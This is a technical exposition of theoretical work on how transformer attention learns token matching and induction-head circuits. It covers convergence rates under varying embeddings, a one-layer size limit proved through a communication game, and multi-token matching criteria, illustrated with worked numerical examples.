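In an experiment for the same paper, the researchers trained a one-head block with a feedforward network, layer normalisation and a linear output layer. They used 15-dimensional embeddings, four token types at distance 3, 300 prompts of 100 examples and 400 epochs (passes through the data). The tasks were cosine functions of varying steepness. In the flatter task ($L=0.1$), the loss fell quickly until about epoch 40 and then steadily until about epoch 250. In the steeper task ($L=1$), it fell quickly until epoch 30, steadily until about epoch 110 and slowly until about epoch 200. All four matching shares approached one, before epoch 300 in the flatter task and before epoch 200 in the steeper one.

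Models learn steeper tasks faster, as the theory predicts, but the effect is smaller than predicted. If training time scaled as $1/L^2$, a tenfold increase in $L$ would shorten training a hundredfold, but the observed difference is modest. One possible reason is that the larger model could rescale its output, which the model in the proof can't do. Steeper functions also led to faster learning in another test, which used random quadratic functions and inputs from a continuous Gaussian distribution. However, the reported results include only the loss, so they don't establish that the attention head was matching tokens.

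### Closer embeddings

The proof has a second gap, which concerns the distance $\Delta$. It derives the updates using only the terms that would remain if the vectors were orthonormal. But when embeddings overlap, a gradient step for one query also changes the scores for similar queries.

Suppose the embeddings are unit vectors, every pair has the same inner product $\rho$, and the labels are independent of one another. With equal counts, every score update is $(1-\rho)^2$ times its value for orthogonal vectors. One factor of $1-\rho$ comes from the overlap between context tokens and the other from the overlap between queries. At $\rho=0.5$, the distance between types is 1, down from 1.41 for orthogonal vectors, and training takes four times as long to reach the same attention shares. At $\rho=0.9$, the distance is 0.45 and training takes 100 times as long. The label variance is the same throughout,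 so this slowdown is in addition to any effect of distance on label differences.

Attention also concentrates more slowly when there is no minimum distance between inputs. In the threshold task of Le and colleagues, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so in a long context many other inputs lie close to the largest positive one. The gradient that sharpens attention is the product of the remaining error and the variance of the attended inputs, and both shrink as attention sharpens. The estimation error therefore falls only as $t^{-1/4}$ with training time $t$, so halving it takes about 16 times as much training. With separated types, the misplaced share of attention falls as $t^{-1/2}$ late in training, so halving it takes about four times as much.

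Li and colleagues obtain a similar dependence for nearest neighbours. They train on random points on a sphere, so no context point equals the query exactly. They define the margin as the difference between the query's squared distances to the nearest point and to the nearest point with a different label. Points with the same label as the nearest one are excluded because attending to them does no harm. On new data, their error bound combines the probability that the margin is too small with a term that shrinks as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent proportional to the margin.

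Embeddings can also change after training. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, take the head that Huang and colleagues' balanced training produces and calculate its scores for a new set of orthonormal vectors. Attention is spread evenly for vectors orthogonal to all training types, and also for one direction within the space those types span, the normalised sum $(v_1+\dots+v_K)/\sqrt K$. For each query, the score updates sum to zero, so by symmetry training never builds up a response to this direction.

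Deng and colleagues then train the head further on the new vectors. They assume that each new vector has an overlap (inner product) of $\gamma$ with one old vector and is orthogonal to the others. Apart from terms of order $1/K$, the match score must still grow by an amount proportional to $1-\gamma^2$, so an overlap of 0.9 requires about 19% of the growth needed for an orthogonal vector. This further training never lowers the old match scores, but it can raise the scores of wrong old types if some overlaps are positive and others negative. In a simulation with two types, where only one type's vector changed, accuracy on the old types fell when the overlap between that type's new and old vectors was close to −1 and improved when it was positive or slightly negative.

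They also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on text pairs from fiction. For three of four other genres, error rose as the embeddings moved away from the fiction average, but for the fourth, travel writing, it fluctuated. The experiment doesn't show that attention caused the rise.

### Classification and relevant examples

In classification, many different inputs share a label, so an exact copy of the query is less important. *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* studies tasks in which one pattern means $+1$ and another means $-1$. Each input is the sum of a relevant pattern and a random amount of an irrelevant one. The head must match the relevant pattern and ignore the irrelevant one. Each of the two label-deciding patterns appears in a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the training examples.

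The theorem requires training prompts whose length grows at least as $1/\alpha$, and a number of training steps proportional to $\alpha^{-2/3}$. Halving $\alpha$, the fraction of relevant examples, therefore doubles the required prompt length and raises the number of steps by about 59%. At test time, at least a fraction $\alpha'/2$ of the examples must contain the query's pattern, and the prompt must have at least $1/\alpha'$ examples. Each pattern must also correspond to the label $+1$ in as many training tasks as $-1$, so that the model can't predict the label from the pattern alone. With $M$ relevant patterns, $M$ well-chosen tasks out of the $M(M-1)$ possible ones are enough.

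Under these conditions, the share of attention on examples with the query's pattern approaches one as the number of patterns grows. The model is more realistic than Huang and colleagues' because its query and key matrices are trained separately and it includes a feedforward layer. However, both matrices start as small multiples of the identity on the input coordinates, so matching patterns already score higher before training. The result therefore explains how training strengthens an initial preference for matches, but not how that preference could develop if it were absent at the start.

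The trained model can handle new patterns if they are orthogonal combinations of old ones whose coefficients sum to at least 1. In tests on a small GPT-2 model, the classification error stayed below 0.01 when this condition held and rose when it didn't. The normalised sum of all training patterns satisfies the condition, yet Huang and colleagues' head fails on it. The models' different starting weights plausibly explain this, since a multiple of the identity responds to every direction.

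*Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger assumption about relevance: every example in the prompt shares a concept with the query. Each concept has two opposite versions, such as positive and negative, and each example is equally likely to show either. The vectors for the two versions overlap, while those for different concepts are orthogonal. The paper proves that the classification error rate falls exponentially with the number of training steps. This is much faster than the convergence in the regression theorems, but classification is an easier target because it needs only the correct sign, which the model can get before attention is close to one.

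Some classification tasks don't call for a match at all. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, ask a softmax transformer to find the boundary between two classes. They use labels $y_i=\pm1$ and combine each example into a vector $z_i=y_ix_i$. If $\theta$ is the current estimate of the boundary's direction, one step of their method adds a multiple of

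$$\sum_i \frac{e^{-\langle\theta,z_i\rangle}}{\sum_j e^{-\langle\theta,z_j\rangle}}\,z_i .$$

These weights are a softmax, and they are largest for the examples that the current boundary classifies worst, not for those that resemble a query. No example has to closely match the query, because every example provides information about the boundary. Zhang and Cao prove that one layer can learn this step when supervised with ordinary gradient descent, and they then apply the layer repeatedly.

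*Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) likewise finds that softmax transformers can classify by a form of gradient descent, with a step size that adapts to the context. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies examples with random label errors. Its formula for linear attention assumes that the context length grows in proportion to the dimension, and the number of training prompts in proportion to the square of the dimension. Experiments with softmax attention showed qualitatively related behaviour. Softmax attention therefore doesn't always lead to token matching. The outcome also depends on whether the model can find the answer at a matching example or has to work it out from many examples.

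The table lists how each condition changes the speed of learning in the settings where attention does select matching or nearby examples.

| Condition | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| One common type, many rare types | Common queries converge first; the bound for rare queries has the same order as with balanced data (Huang and colleagues) |
| Labels twice as large | Attention moves through the same shares four times as fast under gradient flow |
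| Inner product $\rho$ between all types | Training takes $1/(1-\rho)^2$ times as long in the symmetric case |
| No minimum distance between inputs | Error falls as $t^{-1/4}$ in the threshold task (Le and colleagues) |
| Half as many relevant examples | About 59% more steps and prompts twice as long (*How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*) |
| New embeddings with overlap $\gamma$ | The match score's remaining growth is roughly proportional to $1-\gamma^2$ (Deng and colleagues) |

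## How a first layer learns to pass on the preceding token

Unlike the same-token match, the successor match needs an earlier layer that copies each token's identity into the next position. A small one-layer model has no reliable way to make the successor match without this copy.

The correct next token is "Oslo" after the prompt "Ben Rome Anna Oslo Anna" and "Rome" after "Anna Rome Ben Oslo Anna". In a single attention layer, a token's score depends only on the token, its position and the query. "Rome" at position 2 and "Oslo" at position 4 therefore have the same scores in both prompts, and the head can't shift its attention from one city to the other. Only the contributions of the two names change. The output layer would have to compute the answer from a blend of all the tokens and their positions, which gets harder as the prompt gets longer.

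### The size limit for one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) formalized this difficulty as a theorem in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Suppose a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision gives the right continuation for every prompt of $n$ tokens. Then $hmp$ must be at least a constant times $n$, even if the alphabet has only three symbols.

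The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must use it to work out bit number $i^*$. Her message needs at least $k$ bits, because if it had fewer, two different strings would produce the same message and Bob would sometimes be wrong.

The players can use a one-layer transformer to win this game. They write a marker before each of Alice's bits, "?" before bit $i^*$ and "0" before the others, and end the prompt with another "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob has the number 2, the prompt is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?", and the right continuation is the 0 that follows the first "?". Each position adds a separate term to the sums in the softmax, so Alice can add up the terms for her bits without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends Bob the average of her values and the logarithm of her part of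 the denominator, which takes about $mp$ bits. Bob adds his own terms and computes the answer. Alice sends about $hmp$ bits for all the heads together, so $hmp$ can't be much smaller than $k$, which is about half the length of the prompt.

Two layers need far less, since a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and a precision of order $\log n$ bits are enough if the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. The argument does not apply to the second layer because each position by then also contains the preceding token, so the term for one of Alice's bits would depend on the marker before it, which only Bob knows.

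Researchers use two versions of the task. Sanford and colleagues ask for the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the final token. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example "baebcabebdea", whose continuation is "b" because "b" follows the most recent earlier "a". In the Markov chain version, the model averages over all earlier occurrences, so it should give "e" and "b" equal probability. The size limit applies to both versions because, in the proof, "?" occurs only once before the end of the prompt.

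The theorem requires the right answer on every prompt, so a small one-layer model could still be right much of the time. In the experiments in *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), each sequence had its own rule for what followed certain trigger tokens. After a trigger's first occurrence, a one-layer model predicted what followed it with about 55% accuracy. A two-layer model exceeded 99% when the triggers were the same in every sequence.

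### A task with a hidden parent for each position

Nichani and colleagues proved that a first layer trained by gradient descent can learn which earlier token to pass on. In their task, each position $i$ has at most one parent $p(i)$, an earlier position on which its token depends. The parents are the same in every sequence, and the model must learn them. Each sequence has its own transition probabilities, where $\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that a token is $s'$ if its parent is $s$. Tokens at positions without a parent are drawn from $\mu_\pi$, the long-run distribution of the Markov chain defined by $\pi$. The last token is uniformly random, and the model must predict what follows it under $\pi$.

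If every position's parent is the position before it, the task is an in-context Markov chain. If only the even positions have parents, the task has the alternating layout $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$. In both cases, the first layer should learn to attend to the preceding position from each position that has a parent. The proof also covers parents much further back.

The model is a *disentangled transformer*. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to the vector already at each position, which mixes the two. A disentangled transformer appends the output instead, so the vectors get longer with each layer but their parts stay separate. Nichani and colleagues prove that any transformer made only of attention layers has an equivalent disentangled version with the same depth and number of heads.

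For an alphabet of $S=10$ tokens and sequences of length $T=20$, this model has 5,700 weights. The reduced model trains only 310 of them, in two blocks. The first block, $A^{(1)}$, contains a score for each pair of positions and determines the first layer's attention. The second, $A^{(2)}$, contains a score for each pair of tokens and is used to compare the query token with the tokens the first layer copied. The output is then taken from the original tokens at the attended positions.

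Training starts with $A^{(1)}=0$, so the first layer attends equally to all positions up to the current one. $A^{(2)}$ starts at $\beta_0 I$, a very small multiple of the identity matrix. The first stage trains only $A^{(1)}$, and the second trains only $A^{(2)}$.

### Why the parent's score grows fastest

Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in the first layer. If the query token is $s$, the second-layer score of position $i$ is $\beta_0 z_i$, where

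$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}p_{ij}\,\mathbf 1\{s_j=s\}$$

is the attention that position $i$ gives to copies of $s$. Since $\beta_0$ is tiny, the second softmax is close to even, and a first-order approximation gives the predicted probability of token $s'$:

$$f(s')\approx\hat\mu(s')+\frac{\beta_0}{T}\sum_i z_i\big(\mathbf 1\{s_i=s'\}-\hat\mu(s')\big).$$

$\hat\mu(s')$ is the frequency of $s'$ in the sequence, so the model starts by predicting tokens according to how common they are. The small second term raises the probability of tokens at positions that attend to copies of the query.

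The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log f$ for the correct next token. Its derivative divides each change in $f(s')$ by $f(s')$, which is close to $\mu_\pi(s')$ in a long sequence. Averaged over chains, sequences and queries, increasing $p_{ij}$ lowers the loss at a rate of $\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,g_{ij}$, where

$$g_{ij}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid s_j)}{\mu_\pi(s_i)}\right]-1 .$$

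The ratio is the probability that the token at $i$ would have if the token at $j$ were its parent, divided by the overall probability of the token at $i$. If the tokens at $i$ and $j$ are independent, the ratio averages one and $g_{ij}$ is zero.

At the true parent, the pair $(s_j,s_i)$ is a real transition. It consists of the tokens $a$ and $b$ with probability $P(a,b)=\mu_\pi(a)\,\pi(b\mid a)$, which gives

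$$g_{i,p(i)}=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{a,b}\frac{P(a,b)^2}{\mu_\pi(a)\,\mu_\pi(b)}\right]-1 .$$

This is the chi-squared mutual information between a token and its parent. The same formula measures the dependence between any two tokens if $P$ is their joint distribution. Its value is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise.

For other positions, $g_{ij}$ isn't a mutual information, but the inequality $ab\le\frac12(a^2+b^2)$ limits it:

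$$g_{ij}\le\tfrac12\,I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_{p(i)})+\tfrac12\,I_{\chi^2}(s_i;s_j).$$

An earlier token $s_j$ is related to $s_i$ only through the parent, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about $s_i$ than the parent does. Under the theorem's assumptions it contains strictly less, so the right-hand side is smaller than $g_{i,p(i)}$.

The current position needs a separate argument because a token contains complete information about itself. Nichani and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities, averaged over all chains, are the same for every pair of tokens, which makes $g_{ii}$ exactly zero.

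Passing this signal through the softmax gives the update to each first-layer score. Apart from an error that shrinks in long sequences, it is

$$\frac{\eta_1\beta_0}{ST}\;p_{ij}\Big(g_{ij}-\sum_l p_{il}\,g_{il}\Big),$$

where $\eta_1$ is the learning rate. A score rises if its signal is above the current average, and it rises faster if the position already has a large share of attention. Since all positions start level and the parent has the largest signal, its lead keeps growing until its share is within order $1/T$ of one. For a position without a parent, every signal is zero and attention stays roughly even, except at the start of the sequence, where the bounds are looser.

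For a Markov chain, the proof allows the first stage a number of steps of order $T^{3.5}\log T/\eta_1$, so doubling the sequence length $T$ multiplies that number by more than eleven. Much of this growth comes from $\beta_0$, which the proof sets to order $T^{-1.5}$ or less to keep the approximation accurate.

### A two-state example

Suppose there are two tokens and two equally likely kinds of chain. Each token repeats the one before it with probability 0.9 in a "sticky" chain and 0.1 in an "alternating" chain. In both kinds of chain, the two tokens are equally common in the long run.

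Let $\lambda$ be the probability of repeating minus the probability of switching, which is $0.8$ in a sticky chain and $-0.8$ in an alternating one. For tokens $k$ steps apart, the probability that they match minus the probability that they differ is $\lambda^k$. The formula for the signal from $k$ positions back then reduces to the average of $\lambda^{k+1}$ over the two kinds of chain.

| Position | Same token, sticky chain | Same token, alternating chain | Mutual information | Signal $g$ |
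|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 back | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 back | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 3 back | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 4 back | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0 |

The token two back predicts the current token well, but its signal is zero. The two tokens match 82% of the time in both kinds of chain, so comparing them doesn't help determine which kind produced the sequence. Comparing the current token with the one three back does help, and the signal at that position is larger than its mutual information. The gradient therefore doesn't rank positions by mutual information, although the two measures agree at the parent, as the proof requires.

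At position 5, each of the five available positions starts with a 0.2 share of the attention, and the average signal is 0.21. Before it is multiplied by $\eta_1\beta_0/(ST)$, the first update is $+0.086$ for the preceding position, $+0.040$ for the position three back and $-0.042$ for each of the others. The score of the position three back rises at first but falls once the average signal passes 0.41.

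The example also shows why the assumption about average transitions matters. If a fraction $q$ of the chains were sticky, the signal for the current position would be $0.8(2q-1)$, while the signal for the preceding one would still be 0.64. If more than 90% of the chains were sticky, the current position would have the largest signal, and the first layer would learn to copy the token that is already there. The second layer would then attend to copies of the query and predict that the query repeats. That prediction is usually right in such data, but it doesn't come from a successor match.

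### How the second layer becomes an equality test

Once the first layer attends to the parents, the second stage trains $A^{(2)}$. The assumptions are the same for all tokens, so the diagonal entries of $A^{(2)}$ stay equal to one another, as do the off-diagonal entries. Only the gap $\beta$ between the diagonal and off-diagonal values can affect the attention. This gap is the match score from earlier, except that the query now matches a copied token. When $\beta$ is large, $A^{(2)}$ tests whether two tokens are equal.

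Nichani and colleagues show that the gradient increases $\beta$. Its size is approximately another measure of dependence between a token and its parent, which is positive unless the two are independent. In the two-state example, with a perfect first layer, a very long sequence and a sticky chain, the prediction improves as follows:

| Gap $\beta$ | Attention share of positions after the query token | Predicted probability of repeating | Loss |
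|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.350 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.325 |

The true probability is 0.9, and the lowest possible loss is 0.325. The losses are the same for an alternating chain.

The proof tracks $\beta$ until it reaches the order of $\log T_{\text{eff}}$, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective length*. The parent links divide the positions into separate trees, and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves, or end points, in any tree. A Markov chain has a single leaf, so its effective length is $T$. If nearly every position had the same parent, the effective length would be close to one, because the sequence would contain examples only of what follows one token.

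The constant in front of the logarithm is small. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the proof shows $e^\beta$ growing to $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$, which is 1.8 for a sequence of 1,000 tokens. The second row of the table, where $e^\beta$ is 9, would require a sequence of about 280 billion tokens. Training may well sharpen the test much further, but beyond this point the proof doesn't rule out random variation in the sequence outweighing the signal.

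### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 makes these assumptions about the chains and the parents, for some constant $\gamma>0$:

- Every transition has a probability above $\gamma/S$.
- A token's parent affects its distribution: $\sum_s\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\mu_\pi\|^2\ge\gamma^2/S$.
- Renaming the tokens doesn't change the distribution of chains.
- Averaged over chains, every transition has probability $1/S$.
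- At least a fraction $\gamma$ of the positions have a parent.

The effective length must also be at least a polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and $S$. With suitable learning rates and stopping times, the two stages then bring the loss to within order $\log T/T_{\text{eff}}^{c\gamma}$ of its minimum, for some constant $c$, and give each parent a first-layer attention share of at least $1-O(1/T)$.

The two-state example satisfies the first four conditions for any $\gamma$ below 0.2. In the proof, $c = 1/24$, so the exponent is less than $1/120$. Even without the logarithm, the sequence would have to be at least $2^{120}$ times as long to halve the bound. The theorem is therefore informative about which circuit forms, but its loss bound has no practical use here.

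The first condition excludes deterministic rules, so the theorem doesn't cover exact lookup in the alternating layout, where $f(x)$ always follows $x$ and most transitions have probability zero. It also doesn't quite cover the random chains that Nichani and colleagues mention as an example, whose rows of transition probabilities are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The theorem requires every chain to satisfy the conditions, but these chains satisfy them with probability 0.99 for a suitable $\gamma$.

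Theorem 2 covers chains that were absent from training and whose transition probabilities are at least $\gamma/S$. For any such chain, the trained model estimates all the probabilities after the query token to within the same order of error, with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence. A model trained only on repeat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 should thus also work for a chain that repeats with probability 0.7, because the circuit counts transitions in the prompt and does not need to recognise the chain. The alphabet and the positions of the parents must stay the same.

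### Weight matrices as associative memories

A year earlier, Bietti and colleagues had studied how the same circuit forms in a model closer to an ordinary transformer. In their data, most characters followed the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text, which were the same in every sequence. A few characters acted as triggers, each always followed by the same character within a sequence but by different ones across sequences. When the triggers also varied between sequences, a two-layer model reached 95% accuracy in predicting the characters that followed them.

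Their analysis treats weight matrices as associative memories. To pair input vector $u$ with output vector $v$, one adds the outer product $vu^\top$ to a matrix $W$. Multiplying $W$ by $u$ then returns $v$, plus small errors from the other stored pairs. The errors are small because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In the 128 dimensions of their main experiments, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.09 in magnitude. With fixed embeddings, every gradient is a sum of such outer products, so gradient descent builds these memories.

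The circuit needs three learned matrices. In the first layer, the key matrix links each position to the one before it. In the second layer, the key matrix links each token to a re-encoded copy of itself, and the output matrix links each attended token to the corresponding prediction. Fixed random matrices in the first layer produce the re-encoding, which lets the model distinguish an "a" copied from the previous position from an "a" at the current one.

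Bietti and colleagues argue that one gradient step on each matrix is enough, starting with the second layer's output matrix. Attention is still uniform at that point, so this matrix receives an average of all tokens in the context. The average includes the correct continuation because it appeared after the first trigger, whereas any other token is included only by chance. Averaged over many sequences, the gradient therefore links each token in the input to a prediction of that same token. After this step, the matrix stores the correct associations, although the model's predictions are still close to random.

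The next step trains the second layer's key matrix. The output matrix now favours the position that holds the correct continuation. At that position, the untrained first layer has stored an average of all earlier tokens, including the trigger just before it. The trigger's small share of this average is enough for the gradient to link the trigger to its re-encoded copy. The last step trains the first layer's key matrix, which can now lower the loss by increasing the trigger's share.

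This is a heuristic argument more than a full proof. It covers a single trigger and computes the loss only when the trigger appears for the second time. It also feeds only the first layer's output into the second layer's keys, and replaces the second softmax with a linear approximation for the last step. The theorem is informal and has no explicit error bound for the finished model, unlike the theorem of Nichani and colleagues.

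The analysis by Bietti and colleagues requires an alphabet much larger than the context, so that tokens rarely repeat by accident, whereas the one by Nichani and colleagues requires a context much longer than the alphabet, so that every transition occurs often enough to count. The circuit seems to form under looser conditions, since it did so in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues with an alphabet of 65 characters and sequences of 256 characters.

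### What the fixed weights and the stages assume

In the reduced model of Nichani and colleagues, the first layer can compare only positions, the second can compare the query only with copied tokens, and the output can only pass on the attended tokens. Training only has to find the right position and sharpen the match. Finding the position is still a substantial result, because nothing in the model favours the preceding token over any other. By contrast, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes a head that can attend only to the preceding position, so the previous-token head is built into the architecture.

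Experiments support the reduced model's choice of weights. When Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of the disentangled transformer from zero, only the three blocks that the reduced model keeps became large. Across 20 randomly generated sets of parents, positions put an average of 84% of their first-layer attention on their parents. A standard two-layer transformer with random embeddings and feedforward layers developed about the same attention pattern. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the two layers to divide the work this way, because its construction of the circuit doesn't need to compare token content in the first layer or use positional information in the second.

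The starting value of $A^{(2)}$ is a stronger assumption, because the small identity matrix gives the model a weak equality test before training starts. The update to the first layer is proportional to $\beta_0$, so with $\beta_0=0$ the first stage would never begin, and with a negative $\beta_0$ the parent's score would fall.

Training could also produce this test by itself. If $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ both start at zero, the first layer spreads its attention evenly, and the first update to $A^{(2)}$ is proportional to the average of the signal $g$ under that attention. In the two-state example with 100 tokens, this update is positive and roughly a tenth as strong as it would be with a fully trained first layer. The second layer would then start learning before the first, which reverses the order in the proof.

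Other work finds this reverse order. In the experiments of Bietti and colleagues, training the attention matrices did not help until the output matrix had learned its associations, and the second layer's key matrix was easier to learn before the first layer's than after. Muşat and colleagues, who train the three parts together, also find that the output forms first, then the second layer's match, and finally the first layer's attention to the preceding token. Nichani and colleagues can train the first layer first because their model starts with a working output and a weak match.

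On other tasks, the order of the training stages can decide whether training succeeds. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) studies a transformer trained to recognise a formal language. Training fails when one step on the attention weights is followed by full training of the output layer, but succeeds if a single step on the output layer is added at the start. A proof for one schedule is therefore weak evidence about others, including the usual one of training all weights at once.

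*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) uses a more standard architecture, with relative positions, feedforward layers and layer normalisation, but its gradient analysis makes more assumptions. For ordinary Markov chains, it trains one first-layer score for each distance between positions and a single number that scales the second layer's equality test. The distance scores are the same at every position, so the model has to learn only once to attend to the preceding token, while the model of Nichani and colleagues has to learn each position's parent separately. The analysis also assumes that the feedforward layer is optimal and omits layer normalisation from the first of the two training stages.

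The resulting loss bound has the same form as that of Nichani and colleagues, $\log(T+1)/(T+1)^{c\gamma}$. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the disentangled architecture. But because the equality test is built into the analysis, it remains open whether the test would emerge in the fuller model. Both convergence theorems also allow each token to depend on only one earlier token, its parent. With several parents, a model can use several first-layer heads, but identical heads receive identical updates, so something must make them differ before each can learn its own parent.

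## Matching on several preceding tokens

In the prompt "Anna Smith Oslo Ben Smith Rome Anna Smith", a head that matches only the last token divides its attention equally between "Oslo" and "Rome", because each follows an earlier "Smith". To attend only to "Oslo", it has to match "Anna Smith" as a whole.

One-token matches can also fail completely. Suppose every token is 0 or 1, and the next token is 1 with probability 0.9 if the two before it differ and 0.1 if they are the same. In other sequences the rule is reversed, so the model has to infer it from the context. After either token, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so counting what followed earlier copies of the query token is useless. Counting what came two places after them is useless too. To recover the rule, the model has to count what followed each pair of tokens.

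### Copying, selecting and comparing

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn to match on several tokens. In the paper's task, each token depends on $n$ earlier tokens, called its parents. The distances from a token to its parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities differ. The trained model approximates a "generalized induction head", which works in three steps.

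The first attention layer copies. It has one head for each of the $M$ preceding positions, and its scores depend only on distance. A feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then selects. It has a trainable coefficient $c_S$ for every set $S$ of up to $D$ distances. The second attention layer compares the resulting history at each position $l$ with the history of the token to be predicted. Its score is $a\,s_l$, where $a$ is a trainable number and

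$$s_l \approx \sum_S p_S\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the two histories agree at every distance in } S\},\qquad p_S=\frac{c_S^2}{\sum_{S'}c_{S'}^2}.$$

If a single set $S^*$ has all the weight, positions whose history agrees on the whole set have a score of $a$, and all others have a score of zero. As $a$ grows, the output approaches the average of the tokens that followed matching histories. If no history matches, the output is the average of all tokens in the context except the first $M$.

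With $M=3$ and $D=2$, there are seven possible sets of positions, including the empty one, and a total of 17 trainable numbers. The feed-forward layer is designed for this task. A standard feed-forward layer has no separate coefficient for each set, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether training would produce the same selection with a standard layer.

### How the model selects positions

The selected set maximises a quantity that Chen and colleagues call the modified chi-squared mutual information. Let $z$ be a token, $Z_S$ the earlier tokens at the distances in $S$, and $\mu^\pi$ the long-run distribution of a chain with transition probabilities $\pi$. Then

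$$\tilde I(S)=\mathbb E\left[\left(\sum_e\frac{\mu^\pi(z=e\mid Z_S)^2}{\mu^\pi(z=e)}-1\right)\mu^\pi(Z_S)\right].$$

The expression in the large brackets is the signal, which measures how informative the history is about the next token. The last factor is the probability of that history, which penalizes long histories because they are rarer. If there are $d$ symbols and all histories of a given length are equally likely, the formula simplifies to the ordinary chi-squared information divided by $d^{|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of positions in the set.

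The penalty comes from the gradient early in training, when the second layer attends almost evenly to all positions. Increasing $c_S$ moves attention towards positions that match on $S$, but this has little effect on the prediction if few positions match. The gradient is therefore larger for sets that are both informative and often matched.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely symbols, one parent carries information of 0.3, and both parents together carry 0.5. The single parent scores $0.3/2=0.15$ and the pair scores $0.5/4=0.125$, so the model matches on only one parent.

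Chen and colleagues describe this as a compromise between accuracy and the difficulty of finding long matches in a short context. But the formula doesn't include the context length, so the criterion would still select only one parent in a context of a million tokens, where matching on both would be easy.

The penalty is also severe for large alphabets. When the symbols are equally likely, the information can't exceed $d-1$, so a pair can beat a single position only if the single position carries less than 1, which is about 0.1% of the maximum for a thousand symbols. Real text is far from uniform, so this figure doesn't apply directly, but it shows how strongly the criterion favours short histories.

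The model can even select a position that isn't a parent. In the 0-or-1 example, the two parents carry 0.64 together and nothing separately, so the pair scores 0.16. The token three back matches the next token 82% of the time under either version of the rule, so it carries 0.41 and scores 0.205. With a window of three positions, the criterion selects this token alone, which limits the model to 82% accuracy when 90% is possible.

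Chen and colleagues identify two cases in which, if all histories are equally likely, the selected set is exactly the parent set. The first is the single-parent case from the previous section. In the second, the designer knows the number of parents and allows only sets of that size, so every set has the same penalty.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 3.6 of Chen and colleagues assumes gradient flow on the population loss, at least $M$ heads in the first layer and a sufficiently large context length $L$. Like Nichani and colleagues, they require every transition probability to be at least a positive constant, here $\gamma$, which also ensures that the chain settles into its long-run distribution. Under these assumptions, training has three stages.

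| Weights in training | What the theorem guarantees | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward coefficients $c_S$ | The share $p_{S^*}$ of the best set approaches one | Exponential: the remainder shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time |
| First-layer position scores | Each head needed for $S^*$ concentrates on its own position | Polynomial: the bound on the misplaced attention falls as $1/t$ |
| Second-layer scale $a$ | The match becomes sharper, until $a=\tfrac18\log L$ | Very fast at first, then logarithmic |

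The first two stages take time inversely proportional to the starting value of $a$ and to the gap in $\tilde I$ between the best set and the runner-up, so selection is slow when the two sets are nearly tied. For a given starting value of $a$, the selection stage takes time proportional to $\log L$ and the copying stage takes time proportional to $L$. The theorem also requires that starting value to be at most of order $L^{-3/2}$, which makes both stages much longer for long contexts.

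In the last stage, $a$ first grows at a rate proportional to $e^a$. The theorem then gives a rate proportional to $1/a$, which would make $a$ grow as the square root of time, but Chen and colleagues call the growth logarithmic. Logarithmic growth is more plausible because, once most attention is on the matches, the gradient shrinks as the square of the share of attention on other tokens. That square is roughly proportional to $e^{-2a}$, so $a$ grows as half the logarithm of time.

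At the point where the proof ends, a matching position gets $L^{1/8}$ times as much attention as any other. That is a factor of about 1.8 for a context of 100 tokens, and a factor of ten would need 100 million tokens. Like the theorem of Nichani and colleagues, this one identifies the circuit but guarantees only weakly concentrated attention.

The assumption about the starting weights is the most restrictive. To make the heads differ, Chen and colleagues give each one a higher initial score at its own position. The required advantage depends on the information gap. With three heads and three positions, each head must already give its position at least 98.8% of its attention before training. In the example with scores of 0.15 and 0.125, the figure is 99.8%. The theorem therefore mainly explains how training selects among copies that already exist, and explains little about how copying heads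 arise.

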